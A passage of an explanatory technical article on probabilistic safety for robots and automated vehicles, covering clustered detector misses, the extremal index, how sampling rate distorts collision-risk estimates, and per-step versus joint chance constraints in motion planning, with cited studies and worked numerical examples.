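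Suppose that 5% of units have a hidden fault that causes a violation with probability 0.02 at each step, and that the other 95% never have a violation. At the first step, the probability for a unit picked at random is $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$. Survival is

$$S_T = 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.98^T.$$

It is 0.957 after 100 steps and 0.950 after 1,000 (against 0.368 at a constant hazard of 0.001), and there it stays.

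The average hazard among surviving units falls from 0.001 at the first step to 0.00014 at step 101, although no unit becomes safer. The average falls because faulty units drop out, which reduces their share of the survivors from 5% to 0.7%. These average hazards have a finite sum, so survival levels off. Despite the low fleet average, a passenger in a faulty unit has an even chance of a violation within about 34 steps, or just over a second at thirty steps a second.

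Testing each unit before use would help here. After 200 trial steps in a safe place, 1.8% of the faulty units would still be undetected, and about one in 1,080 of the units that passed would be faulty. But dry trials would never reveal a fault that appears only in rain.

### The extremal index

Statisticians who study floods and storms face the same problem, since a river that is very high today will probably be high tomorrow. Their field, extreme-value theory, measures such clustering with the extremal index $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, trace the idea to an approximation that holds for many series. If $F(u)$ is the probability that a single value does not exceed a high threshold $u$, then

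$$P(\text{no exceedance in } n \text{ steps}) \approx F(u)^{n\theta}.$$

The extremal index $\theta$ is defined using a threshold that rises as the series gets longer, so that the expected number of exceedances stays at a fixed value $\tau$. If the probability of no exceedance then tends to $e^{-\theta\tau}$ for every $\tau$, the series has extremal index $\theta$. When $\theta = 1$, the formula is the same as for independent values.

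In the detector example, a missed frame plays the part of an exceedance, and the approximation becomes

$$S_T \approx (1-p)^{\theta T}.$$

The index $\theta$ is usually one over the mean cluster size, here 1/20. So 1,000 frames count as 50 independent ones, and the probability of no miss is about $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, close to the exact 0.598. The half-life is 46 seconds, about twenty times longer than the 2.3 seconds with independent errors. $\theta$ is also the probability that a randomly chosen missed frame is not followed soon by another miss, which is 1/20 in a burst of 20 frames because only the last frame qualifies.

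Buriticá and colleagues illustrate clustering with a series in which each value is the largest of three successive noise values. One large noise value appears three times, so the extremal index is 1/3. A network that combines three frames could behave the same way if one corrupted frame spoiled three outputs.

Ordinary correlation doesn't determine the extremal index $\theta$. Suppose that each value in a series is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus fresh noise, with $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. If the noise is Gaussian, $\theta$ is 1 however close $\varphi$ is to 1. This result describes the limit of ever higher thresholds, and at moderate thresholds exceedances still come in groups. If the noise has heavy tails, so that very large values are less rare, extremes cluster even in that limit. For example, Student noise with four degrees of freedom gives $\theta = 1-\varphi^4$, which is 0.34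 when $\varphi = 0.9$ and corresponds to clusters of about three. An engineer who measures only the correlation between position errors in adjacent frames therefore can't tell how the worst errors cluster.

Janßen and Segers (2022) point out in *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes* that the reciprocal relation holds for a typical cluster but not for the cluster around a randomly chosen extreme. Long clusters contain more extremes, so a random extreme is more likely to belong to a long one. In the two-state model with $L = 20$, the average burst around a randomly chosen missed frame is 39 frames long. An engineer who used 39 as the mean cluster size would put the chance of an error-free run of 1,000 frames at 0.77 instead of 0.60.

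The analyst also has to decide what counts as one cluster. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (Robert, 2008) describes two common rules. One divides the data into equal blocks and treats each block with at least one extreme as a cluster. The other puts two extremes in the same cluster if fewer than a chosen number of ordinary values separate them. If a detector misses nine frames, detects an object once and then misses nine more, the second rule will usually group all 18 misses into one cluster. Whether that grouping matches the danger depends on whether one detection is enough to restart the brakes.

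Published estimates change depending on whether errors are counted by frame or by cluster. *MTBF Model for AVs* counts each of its 17 missed frames as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "per second") and about 0.4 hours between collisions. Counting them as three events, with everything else unchanged, would give about 2.4 hours. The paper acknowledges the problem, noting that one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames give the same error rate over 1,000 frames but differ greatly in practice.

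*Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (Abadi, Freitas and Freitas, 2018) constructs processes for which the reciprocal relation fails. Two other limits matter more for machines. The index is a property of stationary series, whose statistics do not change over time, but many real processes are not stationary, as *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes. A drive from a motorway into a city is one example. The usual theory also requires distant parts of the series to be nearly independent, and the hidden fault violates this because a faulty unit stays faulty. To reproduce the fault's survival curve with the formula above, $\theta$ would have to fall from about 0.44 for 100 steps to 0.05 for 1,000 and 0.005 for 10,000.

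When a violation takes several misses in a row, engineers need the distribution of burst lengths, especially its upper end, because the mean doesn't determine the risk. Suppose that bursts start every 2,000 frames and average 20 frames. If every burst lasts exactly 20 frames, a run of 45 misses never happens. If 95% of bursts last one frame and 5% last 381, the mean is the same, but a run of 45 or more happens every 40,000 frames, or every 22 minutes. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on small-object detection, compares methods by the longest run of consecutive misses for each target. It divides the length of that run by the time the target was present, which makes targets comparable, but a braking calculation needs the length in seconds.

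### A safety case built on sequences

An engineer can also start from the sequences of errors that would cause a crash and work back to the frames. The safety case of Salay and colleagues, which produced the 14-miss stopped-car calculation, does this in a general form. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For each hazard, Salay and colleagues define a driving scenario and the set of error sequences that could cause a crash in it, and then split the probability of a crash into three factors:

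$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{sequence} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{scenario, sequence}).$$

For the stopped car, the first factor is 0.0022 per frame (one stopped car every 500 metres, at 1.11 metres per frame), the second is about $10^{-4}$ and the third is 1, which gives the $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame reported earlier. A new detector changes only the second factor, so the analysis of the scenario and the braking can stay the same. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the template for a camera-based detector, with the same threshold of 14 misses.

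Correlation affects the second factor. Salay and colleagues split this factor by conditions that affect perception, such as rain, crowding or a reflective surface, and allow each condition its own formula for calculating the probability of a dangerous sequence from the frame error rate. If errors are independent, the formula is binomial. If errors persist through the whole approach, the probability of a dangerous sequence is the probability that the first frame is a miss. Salay and colleagues leave separate formulas for typical and unusual cars to future work.

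The effect of that extension is easy to estimate. Let a share $r$ of stopped cars be undetectable in every frame, and let the others behave as in the original calculation for uncrowded scenes. The probability of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the approach becomes

$$(1-r) \times 1.15 \times 10^{-5} + r.$$

If one car in 87,000 is undetectable, the probability doubles. If one in a thousand is, it rises by a factor of almost 90.

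Single-frame test results can't determine $r$. The detector missed 5.2% of 1,479 frames, or about 77. If independent lapses caused all of these misses, the chance of a dangerous sequence is around $10^{-5}$ or lower, but if undetectable cars caused all of them, it is about 0.05. The chance can also be high in intermediate cases. Under the two-state model, with the cautious miss rate of 6.7% and bursts averaging five frames (half a second at this detector's frame rate), the chance of 14 consecutive misses somewhere in the 55 frames is already more than 3%.

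Recording whole approaches and counting the dangerous sequences would avoid any assumption about dependence. Salay and colleagues explain that they don't rely on this because a good detector produces dangerous sequences so rarely that they are hard to count. An intermediate option is to record enough approaches to estimate how long misses last, then use those lengths in place of the independence assumption. That takes far less data than counting crashes, but the estimate will be least certain for the rare cars that a detector never recognises, and these may account for most of the risk.

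## Why does checking more often seem to make a system less safe?

The formulas so far depend on the number of steps in a run, which rises with the sampling rate. Suppose a car is in an unsafe state in one frame out of 100,000. A 33-second drive filmed at 30 frames a second has about 1,000 frames, so the union bound on the chance of a violation is 0.01, and the product formula gives a 0.990 chance of a clean run. Filming the same drive at 60 frames a second doubles the number of frames, which raises the bound to 0.02 and lowers the calculated chance of a clean run to 0.980, even though the car's path is the same.

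Doubling the frame rate does not change the share of frames spent in an unsafe state, but it roughly halves the chance of entering one within a single frame. Survival depends on the chance of entering. In the two-state model of bursts, for example, 1% of frames are missed at either rate, but doubling the rate stretches the average burst from 20 frames to 40 because it lasts just as long in seconds. The chance of 33 seconds without a miss is 0.60 at either rate. The geometric formula treats misses as independent, so it would give 0.00004 at the original rate and 0.000000002 at the doubled rate.

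A faster loop can also add real risk. If errors are independent from frame to frame and one error is enough to cause harm, doubling the number of frames doubles the number of chances for harm. But consecutive positions of a moving machine are never independent.

### A wall three standard deviations away

A drone tries to fly straight along a wall while gusts push it sideways. A simple model of its sideways position is Brownian motion, in which the change over any period is Gaussian, has variance proportional to the length of the period, and does not depend on the earlier path. The flight lasts one unit of time, and $W(t)$ is the sideways position at time $t$, measured in standard deviations of the final position. The wall is at $W = 3$.

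The chance that the drone reaches the wall follows from a symmetry argument, the reflection principle. Once a path touches the wall, it is as likely to end on the far side as on the near side (if we let the model carry on through the wall). So the paths that end beyond the wall are exactly half of those that ever reach it:

$$P\Big(\max_{0\le t\le 1} W(t) \ge 3\Big) = 2\,P(W(1)\ge 3) \approx 0.0027.$$

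Now suppose that a planner checks $N$ evenly spaced instants and adds up the probabilities of being beyond the wall at each one. The sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} P\big(W(i/N)\ge 3\big) \approx 0.0007 + 0.000203\,N.$$

| Instants checked | Sum of the probabilities | Estimate that treats the instants as independent | True chance of reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0027 |
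| 100 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.0027 |
| 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.0027 |

The sums are too large because they count the same path repeatedly. The Gaussian distribution of positions does not account for the wall, so a path that has crossed it is counted again at every later instant it spends on the far side. On average, a path that reaches the wall spends 7.5% of the flight beyond it, which makes the sum about 8 times too large with 100 instants and 76 times too large with 1,000.

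Multiplying the survival probabilities keeps the estimate below one but does not solve the problem. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* gives the general argument. With Gaussian errors, every point on a fixed path has a collision probability of at least some small $\varepsilon$. With $k$ points, the additive estimate is therefore at least $k\varepsilon$, which grows without limit, and the multiplicative one is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which tends to 1. A planner that checked enough points would reject every path, however safe.

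### Collisions between the samples

With five instants, the sum in the table is a third below the true risk. Checking only at the end of the flight would give exactly half the true risk, because the drone can hit the wall and, in the model, be back on the near side by the time of the check. The figure at ten instants is nearly correct only because missed crossings and repeated counting happen to cancel. The union bound is valid for the instants checked, but it does not cover the time between them.

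Sensors can make this worse, because a robot's uncertainty about its position grows between measurements and drops when a new one arrives. A planner that checks for collisions only at the measurements therefore checks when the robot is most certain of its position. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (Mazouz, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared such planners with versions that check the whole segment between measurements. Both had to keep the probability of a collision or an inadmissible control input below 0.1 at each moment they checked. On the hardest map, which had a narrow passage, the robot avoided the obstacles and reached its goal in 5–6% of simulated runs when the planner checked only at the measurements, and in 94–95% when it checked whole segments.

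Part of that gap comes from the discrete planners' rougher model of the motion. The segment method also only approximates continuous checking, because the software tests a fine grid of points within each segment. The limit of 0.1 applies to each moment separately, so the method does not guarantee the 94–95% seen in simulation.

*Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) found a smaller gap. Its planner's guarantees cover only waypoints, the points along a path where it checks for collisions. In two environments, it kept the collision rate at the waypoints within one and a half times the stated limit in 94.4% and 86.8% of test cases. For collisions anywhere along the path, the figures were 87.6% and 82.2%.

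### Conditioning on no earlier collision

One remedy is a conditional estimate, which computes each waypoint's collision probability only over runs that have not yet collided, then applies the product formula. In the wall example, it would give the exact chance that at least one checked instant lies beyond the wall. That chance rises towards 0.0027 as the checks become denser but never exceeds it.

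In practice, planners use a Gaussian to approximate the runs that have not yet collided, and *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* measured the error against simulations of complete runs. In a two-dimensional example with a true collision probability of 1.01%, adding the waypoint probabilities gave 22.67%, multiplying as if they were independent gave 20.35%, and the conditional estimate gave 2.04%. In a three-dimensional example with a heavier robot model, the conditional estimate was 0.59% against a true 0.66%, so it can also understate the risk.

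Overestimating risk by a factor of twenty doesn't necessarily ruin a plan, because Gaussian tails fall steeply. Moving about 20% farther from an obstacle can cut the risk at that point from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. The overestimate becomes a serious problem when the extra clearance closes off a narrow gap and the robot has to take a long detour or finds no path at all.

### Counting only first entries

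Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, avoid the repeated counting by asking when a run *first* leaves the safe set. A run can do that only once, so if $\tau$ is the time of the first exit and $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_k=T$ divide the run into intervals, then

$$P(\text{violation by } T) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} P(t_i \le \tau < t_{i+1}) + P(\tau = T).$$

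This is an equality, whereas the union bound is only an inequality, and a finer division leaves the total unchanged.

Counting only the first entry matters because a Brownian path that touches the wall usually crosses it many times, so a count of every entry still depends on the sampling rate. In the wall example, the expected number of times the path is safe at one check and past the wall at the next is about 0.010 with 1,000 checks and 0.031 with 10,000. This number grows with the square root of the number of checks, more slowly than the sum of probabilities but still without limit.

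To count first entries, a planner needs the probability that a run has been safe so far. Frey and colleagues approximate that probability cautiously and replace the robot's nonlinear motion with a simpler process on each interval. Their estimate converges to the true risk as the intervals shrink, provided the equations of motion and the noise model are correct.

### Bounding intervals instead of instants

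Another approach is to bound the probability of a collision at any moment within each interval and then add the bounds. Patil and Tanaka (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, do this with the reflection principle. They assume that the robot follows its planned velocities without correcting its errors, so its deviation from the path is Brownian, and they replace each obstacle with a flat wall that encloses it. An earlier method bounded the risk in each interval by the probability of reaching the wall at any time since the start, whereas Patil and Tanaka compute the probability for the interval itself. Their tighter version also subtracts a lower bound on the probability that a run collides in two neighbouring intervals, which the plain sum counts twice.

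Interval bounds include every crossing, but they count a run again in each interval it spends beyond the wall. In the drone example, a single interval gives the exact 0.0027, while 100 intervals give about 0.027 and 1,000 give about 0.22. On a real path, the distance to the obstacle varies and a long interval has to use the smallest distance throughout, so short intervals can still be useful.

Patil and Tanaka tested the methods on 100 paths through random environments. The planner had kept the robot's 95% confidence region clear of obstacles at every step, but the average risk of a collision somewhere along the path was still 0.27, as estimated from 100,000 simulated runs per path. The table gives each method's average error and how often its estimate was at least as high as the simulated risk.

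| Estimate | Average error | Paths on which it did not understate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over instants, sampling rate 5 | −0.14 | 28% |
| Sum over instants, sampling rate 10 | −0.002 | 59% |
| Sum over instants, sampling rate 20 | +0.31 | 82% |
| Sum over instants, sampling rate 100 | +2.98 | 100% |
| Earlier interval bound | +0.97 | 100% |
| Patil and Tanaka's interval bound | +0.66 | 100% |
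| The same, less the neighbouring overlaps | +0.28 | 100% |

At a rate of 10, the average error is almost zero, but the sum understates the risk on 41% of the paths. At a rate of 100, the average "probability" is above 3, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The best interval bound is still about twice the true risk on average.

### Stating risk per unit of time

A per-step figure without the length of the step is incomplete, and a rate avoids the problem. If $\lambda(t)$ is the chance of a violation per unit of time among runs that are still safe, then

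$$P(\text{no violation up to } T) = \exp\!\Big(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\Big).$$

For short steps of length $\Delta t$, the conditional hazard is about $\lambda(t)\,\Delta t$, where $\lambda(t)$ is the violation rate. Doubling the sampling rate halves the hazard per step and doubles the number of steps, so the probability of a violation over the whole horizon stays about the same. This assumes that the risk accumulates gradually over time. A fault that occurs at a fixed instant, such as a mode switch, has no finite rate at that instant. In the wall example, the rate is nearly zero at the start and reaches about 0.013 per flight at the end. The rate is hard to compute for general nonlinear systems, so Frey and colleagues work with intervals.

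Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, calculate collision risk over distance instead of time. They consider a round robot and a round obstacle whose position is uncertain. The robot hits the obstacle if the obstacle's centre lies in a strip along the path whose half-width is the sum of the two radii. For small radii, the probability of a collision is roughly the width of that strip times the probability density of the obstacle's position, added up along the path, so it does not depend on the number of waypoints.

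The physical situation determines how collisions at different points depend on one another, and Paiola and colleagues give three examples. Falling rocks can hit a robot at any moment, whatever happened the moment before, so it is reasonable to treat the collisions as independent. A boat in mined water runs a new risk only in the area it has just entered. For a warehouse robot near a pillar, the only unknown is the pillar's position, which never changes, so checking the same stretch of floor more often reveals no new danger.

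In 30 cases of the pillar kind checked against simulation, the strip formula's overall error was about a tenth smaller than that of a sum over 50 waypoints, although its worst single error was slightly larger. The formula is an approximation, not a bound. When a planner used it to choose the shortest path within a risk limit, it understated the risk of every path chosen, and some of those paths exceeded the limit.

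### Simulating whole runs

Simulating complete runs and counting the collisions requires only a time grid fine enough to catch them, and a finer grid has no drawback except longer computing time. However, this method can require many runs. Estimating a risk of 1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 runs, and estimating a risk of one in a million with the same relative precision takes 100 million. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) reduces the number by simulating more of the runs that are likely to collide and giving each one a smaller weight. Patil and Tanaka's plain simulations took 101.5 seconds per path, compared with 2.2 seconds for their best bound.

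A planner can also use the simulated runs to choose a path. In *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) record a value for the worst moment of each simulated run, such as its smallest distance to an obstacle, then limit the average of these values over the worst few per cent of runs. Each run contributes only one value, so a run that stays in collision for 100 time points counts once. Their guarantee covers the full duration, but it holds exactly only in the limit of many samples, and only if the simulated disturbances resemble the real ones.

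## Should the requirement bind each step or the whole episode?

A limit on risk must specify whether it applies to each step or to the whole episode. Suppose a delivery robot must cross ten roads. At each road it can cross immediately, with a 1% chance of a collision, or wait a minute for the lights and cross without risk. If its operator sets a limit of 1% for each road, the robot may cross all ten immediately, and the chance of a collision somewhere on the trip is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If the limit is 1% for the whole trip, the robot may cross only one road immediately, because two such crossings carry a risk of 1.99%.

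In control engineering, a chance constraint is a requirement that must hold with at least a stated probability. The limit for each road is a stage-wise chance constraint, and the limit for the trip is a joint one. Planners and verifiers also use several other forms.

### Which requirement implies which

Let $V_t$ be the event that the system is in an unsafe state at step $t$ (a violation), and let $N$ be the number of violations in the first $T$ steps. The table gives five requirements and the bound each one puts on the probability of at least one violation in $T$ steps.

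| Requirement | Condition | Bound over $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise | $P(V_t) \le \epsilon$ for every $t$ | $T\epsilon$ |
| Expected number | $E[N] \le \delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Joint | $P(V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_T) \le \delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Conditional on the state | $P(V_{t+1} \mid s_t = s) \le \epsilon$ for every safe state $s$ that the system can reach | $1-(1-\epsilon)^T$ |
| Renewed for the next $H$ steps | $P(V_{t+1} \cup \dots \cup V_{t+H}) \le \delta$ for every $t$ | $\lceil T/H \rceil\,\delta$ |

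The expected number of violations, $E[N] = \sum_t P(V_t)$, is at least as large as the probability that a run has any violation, which is at least as large as the probability of a violation at any single step. So a limit of $\delta$ on the expected number implies a joint limit of $\delta$, which implies a stage-wise limit of $\delta$. In the other direction, the bound can grow by a factor of $T$. A stage-wise limit of $\epsilon$ guarantees only $E[N] \le T\epsilon$, and under a joint limit of $\delta$ the expected number can be as high as $T\delta$, if the few runs with violations have one at every step. When a violation ends the run, as a crash does, $N$ is 0 or 1, so the joint and expected-number limits are the same.

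A joint limit also covers every window of $H$ steps inside the horizon, so it implies the renewed guarantee. It does not imply a limit conditional on the state. Suppose the robot encounters dense fog on one trip in 200, drives on blindly, and crashes every time. These crashes occur on only 0.5% of all trips, so the robot can still meet a joint limit of 1%.

People who verify such claims by computer often write them in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about random systems. "With probability at least 0.99, always safe for $T$ steps" becomes

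$$\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.99}\,[\,\mathbf{G}^{\le T}\ \text{safe}\,],$$

where $\mathbf{G}^{\le T}$ means "at every step up to $T$". Moving the 0.99 inside the "always" gives a much weaker requirement:

$$\mathbf{P}_{\ge 1}\,[\,\mathbf{G}^{< T}\,(\text{safe} \Rightarrow \mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\,\mathbf{X}\ \text{safe}\,])\,].$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step", so the formula is the requirement conditional on the state, with $\epsilon = 0.01$. Over 100 steps, the first formula allows a violation in up to 1% of runs, and the second in up to 63%. Replacing $\mathbf{X}$ with $\mathbf{G}^{\le H}$ gives a guarantee for the next $H$ steps from every safe state reached.

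### Why a renewed guarantee does not cover the mission

Many robots use model predictive control, which means they plan several steps ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again from wherever they are. Suppose the delivery robot plans three roads ahead and keeps the collision risk of each plan to 1%. At the first road, it plans to cross immediately and wait at the next two, which meets the limit. At the second road, it plans again to cross immediately and wait at the next two. If it does this at every road, it crosses all ten immediately, with a total risk of 9.6%, although every plan met the limit.

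Planning to the end of the trip does not help if the limit starts afresh each time, because "cross now and wait at all the other roads" also carries a risk of 1%. The robot has to deduct the risk it has already taken. If the limit for the trip is $\delta$ and the first step carries a risk of $r$, the allowance $\delta'$ for the rest of the trip satisfies

$$r + (1-r)\,\delta' = \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta - r}{1-r}.$$

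After one immediate crossing, the allowance is zero and the robot must wait at every other road.

The mission can also exceed its limit when the robot does exactly what it planned. If it crosses immediately at roads 1, 4, 7 and 10, any three consecutive roads include exactly one immediate crossing and so have a combined risk of 1%. The risk for the whole trip is $1-0.99^4$, or 3.9%, and it grows as the trip gets longer.

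### The case for a joint requirement

A joint limit applies to a whole trip, which is the unit an operator uses. If each trip has at most a 1% chance of a violation, then on average at most 10 of 1,000 trips will include one, however the violations depend on one another. The limit also stays the same if an engineer doubles the frame rate, whereas a per-step limit would need adjusting.

Checking only the next step can lead a machine into a state with no safe way out. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a racing driver one metre from a brick wall at 100 km/h, who has no safe action left. In the van example, a car travelling at 50 km/h can no longer stop in time once it is 15 metres from the van. Yet its chance of hitting the van in the next frame is zero. Even if it never braked, that chance would stay zero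 for about 30 frames, so a check on the next frame would detect the danger only at the moment of impact.

Wachi and colleagues require, at every step $t$, that all actions from $t$ to the end of the episode be safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their learning algorithm assumes that the state can move only a limited distance in one step, which excludes Gaussian disturbances, and that the designer knows a conservative policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed. The algorithm departs from this policy only as far as a pessimistic forecast of future safety allows.

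A single limit for the episode also lets a planner take risks where they help most. The delivery robot can save its one immediate crossing for the road with the longest wait. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) limits the total collision probability over $T$ steps because dividing the risk unevenly among the steps can make the plan less conservative.

Planners that guarantee safety over a trajectory by adding up per-step risks tend to be too cautious, as de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*. Such planners count one collision at many steps, and they often add up the risks from different pedestrians too. With 20 steps and five pedestrians, splitting a 5% limit evenly leaves 0.05% for each combination of step and pedestrian. A robot in a crowd may then find no acceptable plan and freeze.

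The planner of de Groot and colleagues limits the joint probability directly. It samples complete futures, each containing a predicted path for every pedestrian, and optimises a path that avoids collisions in all the futures it keeps. Sampling more futures strengthens the guarantee for the whole planned path. In simulations, a mobile robot and a self-driving vehicle moving among pedestrians reached their goals faster than with per-step planners and still met the specified risk limit. De Groot and colleagues report computing times of around 10 milliseconds, compared with about a second for earlier joint methods, so speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer per-step limits. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that predicts the pedestrians, and it covers only the planned path. Because the robot replans as it moves, the limit for the whole mission has the same gap as in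 the ten-roads example.

### The case for limits on each step

A joint limit gets harder to meet as the horizon grows. If even the safest driving carries a hazard of 0.0001 per step, survival drops below 0.99 after about 100 steps, or just over three seconds at thirty steps a second. A planner with a 1% limit over a longer horizon would then have no acceptable plan. This result is partly useful, since it shows that the mission is too dangerous for that limit. But the planner still has to choose an action, and a limit that no action can meet doesn't help it choose the best one.

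The operator also has to decide what counts as an episode. A delivery has a clear end, but a warehouse robot may run for months. Splitting a two-hour drive into two one-hour episodes, each with the original limit, doubles the permitted risk without any change to the car.

If the system can continue after a violation, a joint limit does not discourage further violations. Suppose a robot must keep its speed below a limit near people. Once it exceeds that speed, the run counts as a failure, and exceeding it a hundred more times does not change the joint probability. A limit on the expected number of violations, by contrast, counts every one.

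Zhitnikov and Indelman object to the way a joint limit averages over possible futures. A robot's belief is its probability distribution over its position, which it updates with each new observation. A chance constraint set at the start of the plan adds up the safe trajectories from all the beliefs the robot might later hold. A 1% risk spread evenly over all observations then counts the same as a 1% chance of an observation after which a collision is certain. As in the fog example, a low average risk doesn't protect the people who are there when the risk is high.

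Some earlier planners impose the constraint again from every belief the robot might reach. Zhitnikov and Indelman consider this an improvement but note that nobody has worked out how the threshold should vary with depth in the plan. If the threshold stays the same, a belief one step from the end is allowed as much risk for that step as the starting belief is allowed for the entire plan.

Their alternative sets a limit on each future belief. For example, it might require the robot's belief to put at least 0.99 probability on safe positions at every step of the plan, for at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of possible observation sequences. With $\epsilon = 0$, the planner can discard an action as soon as one sampled observation leads to a belief below 0.99. In their simulations, this was much faster than a chance-constrained planner and led to similar numbers of collisions. But the limit still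 applies to each step separately, so even if every belief meets it, the bound on the chance of a violation somewhere in a 20-step plan is 20%.

Replanning partly answers the objection to averaging, because a robot that resets its joint limit from its current belief must account for the fog it is now in. However, resetting the limit also discards the record of risk already taken. Deducting that risk preserves the limit for the whole mission, but a robot that has used up its allowance may have no permitted action left. A joint limit for the episode can be combined with a looser limit on the risk from each state reached, so that the plan does not accept near-certain failure in rare situations. How much performance this sacrifices depends on the task.

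### Three versions in one planner

Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, put three forms of the constraint into the same planner for an articulated lorry. At each step, another lorry driven by a human may brake or keep its speed. The planner represents the possible sequences of these decisions as a tree, in which each node is a traffic situation with a known probability.

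The joint version adds up the probabilities of all unsafe nodes in the tree and keeps the total below $\epsilon$. This limits the expected number of violations, so it is stricter than a true joint constraint. The stage-based version sets the same limit separately for the nodes at each time step. The node-based version applies the limit to what may follow each branching point, given that the lorries have reached that point, so a situation that arises once in a thousand runs has to meet the same limit as the start.

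In the first test, the two lorries approached a crossing without traffic rules at 20 km/h, each starting 15 metres from it. The plan covered seven steps of 0.7 seconds, with $\epsilon = 0.05$, and the planner knew the true probabilities of the human driver's decisions. A violation meant the lorries came within about 0.6 metres of each other. The table gives averages over 10,000 simulated runs. It includes a robust controller, which must avoid every violation that has a non-zero probability. Costs, which cover delay and harsh driving, are relative to that controller.

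| Constraint | Automated lorry crossed first | Runs with a violation | Violations per run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Node-based | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.01 |
| Stage-based | 49.96% | 4.94% | 0.162 | 0.64 |
| Joint, by expected number | 47.57% | 1.72% | 0.050 | 0.71 |

The stage-based limits guarantee only that at most 35% of runs have a violation, but just 4.94% did, slightly under a joint limit of 5%. The violations clustered because lorries that are too close at one step tend to be too close at the next, and a run with any violation had 3.3 on average. The joint version counted each of these separately, so it reached its 5% limit when only 1.72% of runs had a violation. The stage-based version therefore came closer to the joint limit here, but it could exceed that limit several times over in a scenario with separate dangers at different steps, like the ten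 roads.

The node-based version never crossed first, and its control cost was as high as the robust controller's. That is a lot of performance to give up for protection in every situation, although the scenario was extreme, with a short distance and a 50% chance at the start that the other driver would not brake.

The second test was a lane change in dense traffic. The lorry replanned every 0.3 seconds and used a model of driver behaviour learned from simulated data. The three versions completed the manoeuvre in 77% to 81% of 100 runs, compared with 69% for the robust controller, and none had a collision. The success and timeout rates printed for the node-based version add up to 104%, so at least one is wrong. A four-point difference is within the noise for 100 runs, and zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Börve and colleagues also say that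 the probabilistic guarantee no longer holds once the driver model is learned. Even with a perfect model, each plan covers only 4.5 seconds, and an hour contains 800 such periods.

### Checking a long-run probability at each instant

Planning over a long horizon at every step takes a lot of computation. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, move most of this work offline. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a system starting in state $x$ stays safe for the next $H$ units of time. Their controller may choose an action at time $t$ only if

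$$\text{expected rate of change of } F \;\ge\; -\alpha\,\big(F(X_t) - (1-\epsilon)\big),$$

where $X_t$ is the current state and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (They also allow some nonlinear versions of the right-hand side.) If the long-run probability of safety is above the target $1-\epsilon$, it may fall, but only slowly as it nears the target. If it is below the target, the action must raise it on average.

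Let $m(t) = E[F(X_t)] - (1-\epsilon)$, the average of $F$ over all runs minus the target. The condition gives $m'(t) \ge -\alpha\, m(t)$, so $m(t) \ge m(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If the average starts above the target, it stays above it. The controller needs only $F$ and its derivatives at the current state. Because the condition is linear in the action, a standard optimiser can find the permitted action closest to the original controller's choice.

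Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with one state variable, which had to stay above 1 while the original controller pulled it towards zero. The target probability of staying safe was 0.9 over a window of 10 time units, and each estimate of $F$ used 10,000 simulated runs. They compared the new controller with three that check safety only over the next instant or time step, including one that requires a 0.9 probability at each instant. When every controller took the riskiest action it allowed, the new one kept the average long-run probability of staying safe close to 0.9, and the others did not. Using 10,000 runs is accurate enough for a target of 0.9, but for a tolerated risk of one in a million, nearly every set of 10,000 runs would contain no violations.

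The guarantee covers a moving window. At every time $t$, the system stays safe from $t$ to $t+H$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Like any renewed guarantee, it weakens over longer missions. For a mission of ten such windows and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the union bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is 1, which guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues also allow a window that always ends when the mission does. At time $t$ the guarantee then covers only the rest of the mission, so a run that left the safe set earlier and came back can still count as safe. The guarantee covers the whole mission only at the start, where the theorem assumes it rather than proving it.

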